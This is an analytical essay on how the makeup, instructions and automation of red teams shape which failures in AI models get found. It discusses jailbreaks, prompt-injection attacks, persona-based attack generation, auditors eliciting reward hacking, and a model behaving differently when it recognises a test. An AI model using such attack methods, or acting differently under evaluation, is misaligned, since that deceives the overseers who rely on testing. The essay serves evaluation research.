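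Nielsen's data offer little support for this worry. About four in five double specialists did not report that the error message offered no help, but the other groups missed this problem even more often. The students did not do better than the specialists on any problem. However, the study had no real users, so it couldn't reveal problems that callers would run into but no evaluator had thought of.

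There is better evidence that experts test what interests their profession. Chang and colleagues wanted participants to be free to ask whatever they would ask a truly helpful assistant. They acknowledge that health organisations were mostly considering language models for administrative work, such as summarising text and writing notes, but only 54 of the study's 376 prompts (14%) asked for a summary or a note, while 112 asked about treatment plans. The failure rate was about 23% for summaries and notes and 16% for treatment plans, so the tasks participants tested less were, if anything, more likely to go wrong. In Balazadeh and colleagues' workshop, 15 of the 32 failing prompts concerned treatment and two concerned documentation.

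Experts may also write prompts differently from the people who will use the product. Both medical exercises asked for realistic clinical prompts, and Balazadeh and colleagues explicitly assumed that users would be well-meaning health workers. A clinician typically supplies the relevant test results and uses the right terms, while a worried parent may leave out an important symptom. *MedRiskEval* (2025) therefore assesses risks to patients, clinicians and general users separately. Even good imitations of users can't show how common a failure is. NIST notes in its ARIA design document that red teaming gives no direct insight into whether a harmful behaviour appears in regular use.

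Adding technical people to a red team doesn't guarantee a wider search. Of the 772 unsafe outputs in Gehrmann and colleagues' data, 394 involved attempts to override the system's instructions, partly because testers used such attacks to reach other kinds of failure. Of the 10,400 inputs, only 10 counted as discriminatory and 46 as offensive. Testers were reluctant to write such inputs, and the events hadn't targeted them.

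Mixed teams are often proposed as a way to make up for each profession's blind spots, but none of these medical or financial exercises compared a mixed team with a uniform one. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, credits teams of clinicians, computer scientists and ethicists with finding weaknesses more comprehensively. The kidney formula makes this plausible, and the railway signalling experiment found that pairing people trained in different methods left fewer faults undetected. However, the meta-analyses found only a tiny average benefit from job-related diversity in work teams. Mixed teams may also be uncommon in practice, since none of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reported working with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming.

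A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give teams of clinicians, teams of engineers and mixed teams the same model, instructions and number of hours. Clinicians who don't know which team wrote each prompt would then judge all the answers, including those the testers thought were fine. This would show how many failures the engineers had provoked without noticing. If there were many, a developer could keep its engineers and hire clinicians to read their transcripts.

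## Whether instructions and automated testers matter more than people

A developer that can't recruit a clinician or a tester from Ghana can instead write better instructions for its existing testers or have a program do the prompting. Both options are cheaper, and researchers have tried both, but their studies rarely allow a comparison with changing who the testers are.

### Changing only the instructions

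Feffer and colleagues looked at what organisations tell their testers. Of the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed, 38 used people and 190 used programs. Instructions for people usually open with a goal and often list what testers must not do. Instructions for programs usually open by assigning a role, such as expert red teamer, and often state that no ethical limits apply.

The researchers took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one in nine versions. Each version named one of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm, or harm to a person's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, from the general kind down to a specific example. This gave 45 sets of instructions. One attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers ran them all against five models, including the attacking model itself. Of the resulting 22,500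 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had worked.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

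Very specific instructions worked better than moderately detailed ones only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more detailed. One heavily guarded model gave harmful answers to 13.9% of the broad attacks involving physical harm but only about 5% of the more specific ones, apparently because naming a grave danger made it refuse.

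The results on examples and definitions are weaker evidence because they come from comparing five original texts, some with examples and some without, that also differ in other ways.

The researchers also compared how the choice of harm and the choice of model to attack affected success. A typical change in the kind of harm named multiplied the odds of success (the chance that an attack works divided by the chance that it fails) by about 1.24, and a typical change in the model under attack multiplied them by about 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The choice of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, but both figures are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models. Wording may explain little of the 1.24, since a model can have weaker safeguards against one kind of harm than another.

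These results don't show whether instructions matter more than people, since no people took part and the attacker's expertise stayed fixed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model, the same patterns appeared but success rates were higher overall, so the attacker mattered too. The researchers also measured only success rates, not coverage. Attacks written from examples may work more often because they copy the examples, much as "red paint" spread through the PLACES submissions after the workshops.

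Any ranking would also depend on which options the researchers compared. The choice of people would seem to matter more than the instructions if clinicians and engineers worked from nearly identical briefs, and less if similar engineers worked from very different ones.

### An experiment that changed both

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied both the tester and its instructions, although their testers were also programs. They used Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays everyone in it except the model under test. A panel of other models then scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly the unwanted behaviour appeared.

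One of the behaviours was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround on a coding task that was impossible to complete properly. In some runs, the auditor also received the abstract of a research paper on this behaviour and records of the tested model's results on the paper's benchmark.

| Model tested | Auditor | Standard instructions | With the extra material |
|---|---|---|---|
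| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 9.1 |

Switching from the GPT auditor to the Grok auditor raised the score by 2 to 3 points, and adding the material raised it by 3 to 4.5 points. Most of the increase from the material came from the abstract alone, so a paragraph describing the behaviour raised the score about as much as switching auditors did, or more.

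But the extra material had no clear effect when the researchers described reward hacking in different terms, or on the two other behaviours they tested. Neither auditor was better at everything. On sycophancy, Grok got a higher score from DeepSeek than GPT-5.6 Sol did (7.4 against 5.7), but GPT-5.6 Sol got the higher score from Grok (3.4 against 2.4). With only about 20 runs for each combination, some of these gaps may be due to chance. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before relying on one.

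### Spreading testers out

Instructions can also keep human testers from concentrating on the same area. *STAR* did this by randomly generating assignments. Each assignment specified a rule to break, how aggressively to attack, a type of use (such as entertainment or looking up information), and sometimes a target group. The tester could then choose any topic.

Attacks were spread fairly evenly across the groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. The researchers couldn't recruit enough participants from those three groups. Because the method matched participants to target groups, an even spread still depended on who had signed up.

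The researchers then compared their conversations with data from Anthropic's crowdworkers, from DEF CON, and from real users who had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to group them by similarity into twenty themes.

| Source | Most common themes | Share in the top three themes | Share about advice and recommendations |
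|---|---|---|---|
| *STAR* | Gender and race bias, racism, medicine | 56% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts, creative and sexual writing, crime | 52% | 0.5% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training, personal and financial data, passwords | 43% | 0.4% |
| Flagged by users | Advice and recommendations, software and images, refusals | 55% | 30% |

The assignments clearly steered testers to the themes the researchers wanted. The researchers also conclude that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones, but this is harder to establish from this data. Their own conversations were the most concentrated of the four sets, measured by the share in the top three themes. DEF CON's instructions weren't very open-ended, since its organisers had set 21 challenges. Its many conversations about financial data probably reflect a popular challenge involving a hidden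 credit card number. The exercises also used different people and models, and the researchers acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

The last column may be the most useful to a developer. Nearly a third of the conversations users flagged concerned advice and recommendations, a theme that hardly appears in any of the red-team data. A developer that read the complaints could add this theme to its red-team assignments without recruiting anyone.

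### When an instruction can replace a tester

An instruction can replace a missing tester if somebody knows about the failure, can describe it, and can explain how to recognise it. The outdated kidney formula meets all three conditions. A doctor could tell an engineer to request a calculation with the old formula and check whether the model gives a warning. The engineer could then test every new version without the doctor.

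Instructions for testing for prejudice against graduates of regional Korean universities are harder to write. A developer could list the common stereotypes, but participants in the Korean study thought of some follow-up questions only because an answer reminded them of something that had happened to them. An instruction to press further when an answer feels familiar doesn't help a tester who has never had such an experience.

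Sometimes nobody involved knows enough to write the instruction. *STAR* points out that a developer can change one list to make its method generate assignments about caste instead of race. But someone first has to think of caste, as the Indian team did in Singapore's first challenge. After that, a developer could give the assignment to anyone.

Suppose a model has 100 failures that concern life in one country, and a local adviser has listed 60 of them. An outsider with the list has a 50% chance of finding each listed failure and a 5% chance of finding each of the other 40. A local tester without the list has a 25% chance of finding each of the 100. Working alone, the outsider finds 32 failures on average and the local tester finds 25. But five outsiders working separately find about 67 between them, while five local testers find about 76, because the outsiders soon run out of listed failures.

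A developer could get the benefit of both by having local testers work first and adding their findings to the list for everyone else. A developer that replaces local testers with instructions still has to choose an adviser to write the first list, and that adviser affects coverage as much as any tester does.

### Automated testers against people

Automated testers also need instructions, but they can make far more attempts than people. In an early demonstration, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to find offensive replies. About 3.7% of the questions, more than 18,000, produced one.

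The researchers compared the automated questions with ones that paid human attackers had written for an earlier project. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with between 2% and 19% of the automated ones, depending on the method. The researchers took this as a sign that people and programs focus on different failures, and they described automated testing as a complement to manual testing. Models have become much stronger since 2022, so the result is weaker evidence about current automated testers than about those used then.

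Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a much stronger tester. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained it by rewarding successful attacks while the models it attacked learned to resist. The researchers then took scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition, removed the human competitors' attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans had. Its predecessor GPT-5.5, with one attempt and no practice on the target, roughly matched the humans.

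The researchers caution that people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack" that GPT-Red did not consider. The comparison could not have measured that ability, because each scenario already specified the goal and where the attack had to go. It was also fairly easy to check whether an attack had reached its goal. The result provides strong evidence that a program can beat people at getting a model to fail in a known way, but little evidence about how well it can choose what to test or recognise a subtle failure.

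GPT-Red's training also focused on prompt injection, with less work on long conversations or on getting a model to give prohibited answers. For prompt injection, though, developers now have little reason to expect that a more varied group of people would find more working attacks in scenarios like these. When OpenAI reran the human competitors' attacks on its newer GPT-5.6, none worked, while GPT-Red still succeeded in a small share of attempts (under 4%). The competitors had not written their attacks for GPT-5.6, so people writing new attacks for it might have done better.

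### Programs that repeat themselves

A program that makes a million attempts may still cover only a small range of attacks. The most successful method that Perez and colleagues tried got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The attackers that OpenAI trained against a single model also often converged on a narrow class of attacks.

Training against several models helped. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks an early version of GPT-Red had developed for one of nine models did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Training a single target alongside the attacker may not be enough. Tava cites earlier experiments in which attacks became less varied during this kind of training. Tava looked for the cause but ran each version of the experiment only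 once, so the answer is tentative.

Another way to add variety is to give a program an invented identity, or persona. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a program that rewrites harmful requests in many ways. Some personas were expert attackers and others were ordinary users with a job, a religion and political views. On one target model, the best persona, a "historical revisionist", raised the attack success rate from 11% to 28%, but the prompts became more alike.

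The follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), covered six target models. The variety score in the table is higher when prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Average success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| One expert (historical revisionist) | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| One ordinary user (yoga instructor) | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| New experts generated during the run | 22.3% | 0.63 |
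| New ordinary users generated during the run | 16.0% | 0.67 |

Expert personas mostly raised success, while user personas mostly raised variety. Generating new experts throughout the run improved both. The researchers suggest that a persona's stated motive helps an attack work, while details of daily life move it to new subjects. However, the variety score measures only differences in the wording of prompts, and the experiment did not count distinct failures, so a program could switch from yoga to politics between prompts and still find the same failure twice.

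The researchers don't claim that a persona reproduces what a real person would do. They found some of the generated personas stereotypical and recommend that a member of the relevant community review or help write the persona when the stakes are high. This fits the earlier finding that telling models to judge as members of a minority group moved their ratings further from those of real members.

### What people did with personas

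In the 2026 study, 11 practitioners also worked with personas. They first rewrote harmful prompts by hand, then used a menu of risks and attack styles, and finally wrote their own personas and edited the prompts a program generated from those personas.

All but one of the testers wrote a persona based on themselves, often including their hobbies and where they grew up. Some held back when they wrote as "I" and were more willing to push for harmful answers through an invented character. A persona might therefore spare testers some discomfort, but it also moves the test further from their own experience.

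The program surprised participants with prompts it had developed from their own descriptions. One participant, a product designer, got a prompt written in the voice of a designer who resented the time spent on accessibility, and the prompt worked on the model. Another thought most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than like members of it, but that they could still be a starting point.

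People who edited the program's prompts more tended to have more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (−0.68). With only 11 people, either correlation could be far off, and everyone used the personas last, after two rounds of practice. Still, Deng and colleagues' results are some evidence that personas worked best as drafts for a person to improve.

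### Mixing models on a team

If one automated tester keeps repeating itself, a developer might add testers built on other companies' models. The mix of models is then part of the team's composition, and it helps only if the models miss different failures.

There is little direct evidence about attackers. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports that one improved automated tester found five attacks, all of the same type, while a group of three simpler testers found two, of different types. These numbers are very small, and in another set of three runs with simple testers, two runs found nothing. The group's members also differed in how they worked, and the improved tester had advantages they lacked.

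Research on other writing tasks suggests that models from different companies may produce similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that they often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended the comparison to 13 languages. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same content, two answers from the same model averaged 0.86 and two answers from different models averaged 0.75. Switching models therefore added some variety, but most pairs of models were still more alike than pairs of people.

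In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request will naturally resemble one another. They found that this explains much, but not all, of the measured similarity. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, as generated personas did in red teaming. A developer that wants varied attacks may therefore gain more by varying the prompts it gives one model than by giving several models the same prompt.

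### Mixing models as judges

Researchers know more about models as judges, because they can check each verdict against a known answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information:

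effective number of judges = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, which would almost never happen with independent judges. By a similar estimate, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the task.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number fell to 1.9.

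Other studies also find shared errors but disagree about how much mixing models helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two versions of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models in forecasting, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

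Correlations of this size would cause a red team to miss more failures. Suppose two judges each overlook 30% of real failures. If their errors were independent, 9% of failures would get past both. With a correlation of 0.39, the share would be 0.09 + 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 17%. None of these studies used red-team findings, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

A developer can find out which AI judges make the same mistakes by having people label a sample of outputs and comparing the judges' answers with those labels. In Kohli's data, the estimate of how much the errors overlap settled after about 200 questions. The developer could then choose the judges whose errors differ most, whichever company made them. But the check works only if the people who label the sample can recognise the failures. If none of them knew that a left-handed wave is rude in Ghana, they would label it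 harmless, and a panel of models that all missed the problem would appear to have made no mistake.

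## How AI laboratories choose and report their red teams

In 2022 Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an unusually detailed account of one of its red teams, with a table of the testers' gender, age, ethnicity, education and disabilities. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) explain that they collected this data anonymously, so they couldn't connect anyone's background with that person's attacks to see whether different people found different failures.

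### Anthropic's crowdworkers

The team consisted of 324 people in the United States, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, both online marketplaces for freelance work. They made 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes and with different kinds of safety training. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so the whole dataset took at most about 3,900 hours (38,961 ÷ 5 ÷ 2).

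Only 115 of the 324 workers answered the demographic survey, so the demographics of the other 209 are unknown. Ganguli and colleagues note that White people were slightly over-represented and that 66% of respondents had a degree, compared with 33% of the US population. The gaps among smaller groups look larger. Three respondents were Asian, one chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish", and none were under 25. Respondents seem to have given only one answer on ethnicity, so some Hispanic respondents may have chosen "White".

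The workers also contributed very unequally. About 50 of them wrote about 80% of the attacks, roughly 620 each, while the other 274 averaged about 28. The chance that two randomly chosen attacks came from the same person is therefore at least 1.3%, which is what it would be for a team of 77 people who all wrote the same number. Even an accurate demographic table of the team may badly misrepresent the people who wrote most of the attacks, because it counts every member once.

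Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks on their models' ability to write programs, such as a request for software to knock a website offline, even though the models' training data included Python code. They think more domain experts might have tried this. They also say they could have mentioned it in the instructions but left it out to encourage creativity. Either more experts or different instructions might have produced such attacks, but nobody compared the two.

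Anthropic's own staff found the other gap when they tested the models informally. One model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, for example by entering "4chan mode" (4chan is an anonymous message board known for such text). The crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of this kind, so this is a rare published case of one group of testers finding something that a much larger group had missed. The staff knew the models better and weren't paid per task, so the case doesn't show which difference between the groups mattered.

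Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful. Three reviewers later read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attack's success on the scale the worker had used. Agreement among the reviewers and the worker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Judging some of the attacks also required knowledge that the workers may not have had. A worker who asks for instructions for making methamphetamine can see that the model has answered, but needs to know some chemistry to judge whether the answer is dangerous.

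The reviewers could label each conversation with up to two topics from a list of 20, and they often chose "other". Ganguli and colleagues took this as a sign that people find attacks that aren't on any list, and suggested combining open exploration with a list of known harms.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers left open the question "Who should red team and why?" Two years later, a survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues sorted red teams into three types (subject experts, crowdworkers and language models) and found no shared standard for what developers should report about them. A developer can name the type without disclosing how much its testers differ from one another. For example, Anthropic's testers and a crowd drawn from thirty countries would both count as crowdworkers.

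### Matching testers to threats

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI decides whom to recruit by first asking what it doesn't yet know about a model and which dangers testers should keep in mind, or "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it looked more for experience with misleading pictures and with bias in how pictures represent people.

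Ahmad and colleagues list ways a team might vary, from profession to language, but they give no rule for deciding which of these differences matter for a given model or how many people of each kind to recruit. In this method, those decisions are supposed to follow from the threats.

Any threat model contains only the dangers somebody has imagined. This weakness also affects recruitment, because the company chooses outside testers to match its staff's first list of dangers, though the testers may broaden that list once they arrive.

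A tester's identity can also matter regardless of what the tester knows. Two people who read the same words to a voice model give it different input because they sound different. The people who tested the spoken version of GPT-4o had a range of voices and accents, and OpenAI later used their recordings to check how well the model performs for different speakers.

At Microsoft, specialists seem to come in later, when Bullwinkel and colleagues' team has an output it can't assess. They can recognize a finding that nobody on the team understands, but this doesn't help if the team never asks the question that only a specialist would think of.

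OpenAI has since separated some of its work with experts from red teaming. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "expert probing", in which specialists try a model on their own tasks and fill in a survey, while red teamers try to break particular safeguards. Before the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts worked through biological scenarios they had invented, using a version of the model that never refuses. They scored how much its answers would help an expert like themselves and how much they would help a novice.

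It makes sense to have experts check whether a laboratory protocol is correct, since a novice can't tell. Their estimates of what a novice would gain are less reliable. A virologist may no longer notice the steps that would stop a beginner, or may assume a beginner would get stuck on steps that a patient one could work out. A panel of experts could check its estimates by watching novices try harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

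Specialists may be much scarcer outside the largest companies. None of the 22 dataset practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reported red teaming with experts from outside computer science. This is consistent with OpenAI's account of its own campaigns, but other developers may rely on such datasets when they can't afford a red team. Ahmad and colleagues admit that their kind of red teaming takes more time and money than many organisations have.

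### What a recent system card discloses

A system card describes a developer's tests and safeguards for a model it is releasing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that can find unknown security flaws and write programs to exploit them. Much of the red teaming therefore concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The table compares three exercises from the card with Anthropic's red teaming by crowdworkers. "Not stated" means that the developer's description of the exercise omits the point.

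| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Outside firms, GPT-6 Astra | Automated jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra | Biosecurity workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 324 people | Four organisations, people not counted | Not stated | 25 people |
| Fields | Unknown to Anthropic | Red teaming, other fields not stated | Does not apply | Virology, synthetic biology, AI in biology and others |
| Countries or languages | United States, languages not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
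| Demographics | Survey of 115 | Not stated | Does not apply | Not stated |
| Time | At most about 3,900 hours (estimated above) | Not stated | 200,000 GPU-hours for one part | Two days |
| Internal or external | External | External | Internal | External |
| Human or automated | Human | Both | Automated | Human |

The workshop participants helped OpenAI choose what to look for, but didn't attack a model themselves. They helped work out how someone might misuse future models to create a biological weapon, and which tests would give warning of it.

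OpenAI reports its automated testing much more precisely than its human testing. For the earlier GPT-5.6, it reported spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU running for about 80 years, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The same summary mentions "expert humans and external testers" but gives no number for them.

The two GPU figures can't show whether testing grew or shrank, because the Astra figure covers only part of the search and leaves out the computation the attacking models used. Neither figure is a good measure of coverage, since a search can run for hours and keep finding the same jailbreak.

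The four outside firms had tested OpenAI's models before. OpenAI argues that this experience helps because testers learn its policies and safeguards and refine their methods from one launch to the next. OpenAI also let the firms see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users can't. The firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company put fixes in place. Much of the internal testing had access to the model's private reasoning and to the safeguards' written policies, which made the search easier. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the four outside firms found weaker versions of the same jailbreaks, or whether they tested before or after the fixes. The results therefore don't clearly show that an internal, largely automated team found what the outside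 firms missed.

Among the other outside organisations, SecureBio tested the biological safeguards, Irregular tested hacking ability, and Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could hijack the model. OpenAI also lists the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside evaluators of the model's alignment. In its 2025 account of external testing, the company says it wants a "diverse group of qualified assessor organizations". It therefore mainly means a variety of organisations and methods. Five organisations may well test in different ways, but they may also all hire from the same few university departments.

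Users also act as testers. To measure factual errors, OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a mistake. A company with users all over the world can collect complaints from more places and professions than it could recruit testers from. But users can report a failure only after they have encountered it, and only if they recognise it, so a patient who believes a wrong dose is correct has no reason to complain.

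A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whoever runs it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the GPT-6.2 system card, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Attacks that look like ordinary requests might therefore become more valuable. People who can imitate ordinary users convincingly could then have an advantage over people who know many jailbreaks, although OpenAI's finding alone doesn't establish that.

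### From finding to fix

Outside testers at SecureBio found one problem with GPT-6.2 Astra in time for OpenAI to correct it before release. According to their *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), they received the model on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. When they switched off the separate filters for dangerous biology, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although comparable early versions of previous models had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

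Users probably would not have encountered this failure immediately, because every version with the full safeguards refused the requests throughout. The correction still matters because a model that refuses on its own provides some protection if the filters fail.

SecureBio could describe the problem exactly because it had a fixed set of requests, results from earlier models to compare with, and a count of refusals that OpenAI could check. Some testers felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was slightly off, but they had much less evidence to give OpenAI, which released the update.

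A more varied team might not have prevented that release, because the existing testers already suspected a problem but lacked a way to turn their suspicion into a finding. The team's composition may still have mattered, since a psychologist who studies flattery might have named the problem. But even that tester would have needed a place in the report for a concern outside the usual categories, and someone at OpenAI willing to weigh it against good scores.

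Laboratories can also fail to act on findings that testers have reported clearly. Ahmad and colleagues explain that once a campaign ends, OpenAI has to decide which examples its existing policies cover. If no policy applies, the company must decide whether to write a new one or change how it wants the model to behave. A jailbreak that produces bomb instructions fits an existing policy, but a picture of a man waving with his left hand probably doesn't. Whether the company acts on the picture then depends on whether the person sorting the results accepts the tester's explanation, so local testers could do their job perfectly and still have no effect.

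*Organization Matters*, the 2025 interview study, describes resistance and inertia inside organisations, and harms to vulnerable users that were discovered only after release. Recruiting different testers wouldn't remove these internal obstacles.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside reviewers recommended changes to this test, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had not adopted the others. If laboratories did the same with red-team findings, outsiders could see whether they were rejecting more reports from some kinds of testers than from others. Laboratories would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

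Outside testers can't easily fill the gap by publishing everything. OpenAI's assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. In the contract excerpts it has released, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work the assessor produced with them. OpenAI says the review protects secrets and catches factual errors, and several assessors have published reports after it. Payment never depends on the result. Even so, a company that can withhold approval has some control over what the public learns about the failures its testers found.

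### How practice compares with the evidence

Recruiting experts in a particular threat is the best-supported part of these methods. When OpenAI recruits biologists to look for biological threats, it is counting on the kind of advantage that Nielsen's telephone specialists had in finding telephone problems.

The railway signalling experiment supports using several organisations with their own methods. GPT-Red's results against human competitors are good evidence for automated jailbreak testing where a program can check the result.

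Much less evidence supports varying age, gender and education without a particular threat in mind. Ahmad and colleagues offer no results showing that it helps, and the meta-analyses of work teams give little reason to expect that it would. By contrast, a laboratory worried about how a model treats older people has a specific reason to recruit some, and can give them the questions where their experience is likely to matter.

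Laboratories seem to pay less attention to the mix of people who judge the results. *STAR* found a clear difference between insiders and outsiders only in their ratings, so a company that varies its attackers but has a uniform panel sort the findings may be varying the wrong group. The mix of judges matters more for stereotypes, career advice and pictures of greetings than for jailbreaks. OpenAI grades cybersecurity jailbreaks partly by whether the model can still complete a benchmark of exploits, which doesn't depend on the judge's background.

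Rehiring the same four firms probably makes each one better at finding the failures it already looks for. The added experience does little to help them find failures that none of them looks for, and if the firms learn from each other's published attacks, their findings may overlap more with every launch. OpenAI could measure this by hiring one new firm for each release and counting how many of its findings the other four had not reported.

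### Who found what

In their descriptions of these exercises, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many failures each type of tester found, or how many were found by more than one tester. Anthropic's remark about role-playing comes closest, but it is a single example without a count.

Without such counts, a reader can't tell whether a company's outside firms find different failures or the same ones. If they mostly find the same ones, the company should replace some of the firms with testers who work differently.

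Anthropic could have learned more from its survey by giving each worker a random code and attaching it to both their answers and their attacks, without anyone needing to see a name. The codes would not have protected everyone, because publishing results for non-binary testers on a team with only one non-binary respondent would reveal that person's results.

They would not have settled much about small groups either. Ten of the respondents, for example, were Black. Even if each of them had written a thousand attacks, the data would describe the habits of ten people, and one very active worker's personal habit could have looked like a group difference. To compare groups, a laboratory would have to recruit enough people from each and limit how much any one person contributed.

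Professions and organisations would be easier to start with, because they raise fewer privacy problems and laboratories already use them to choose testers. The need for secrecy is a weak reason not to publish the totals. Ganguli and colleagues point out that most organisations have strong reasons not to share what their red teams find, and details of a biological jailbreak could help an attacker. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from a statement that biologists found 12 failures, security engineers found 15 and three were common to both.

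OpenAI already has much of the data needed for such a count. It asks the four outside firms to submit complete records of their attacks so that it can reproduce the attacks. It can compare the records from all four, although each firm can see only its own.
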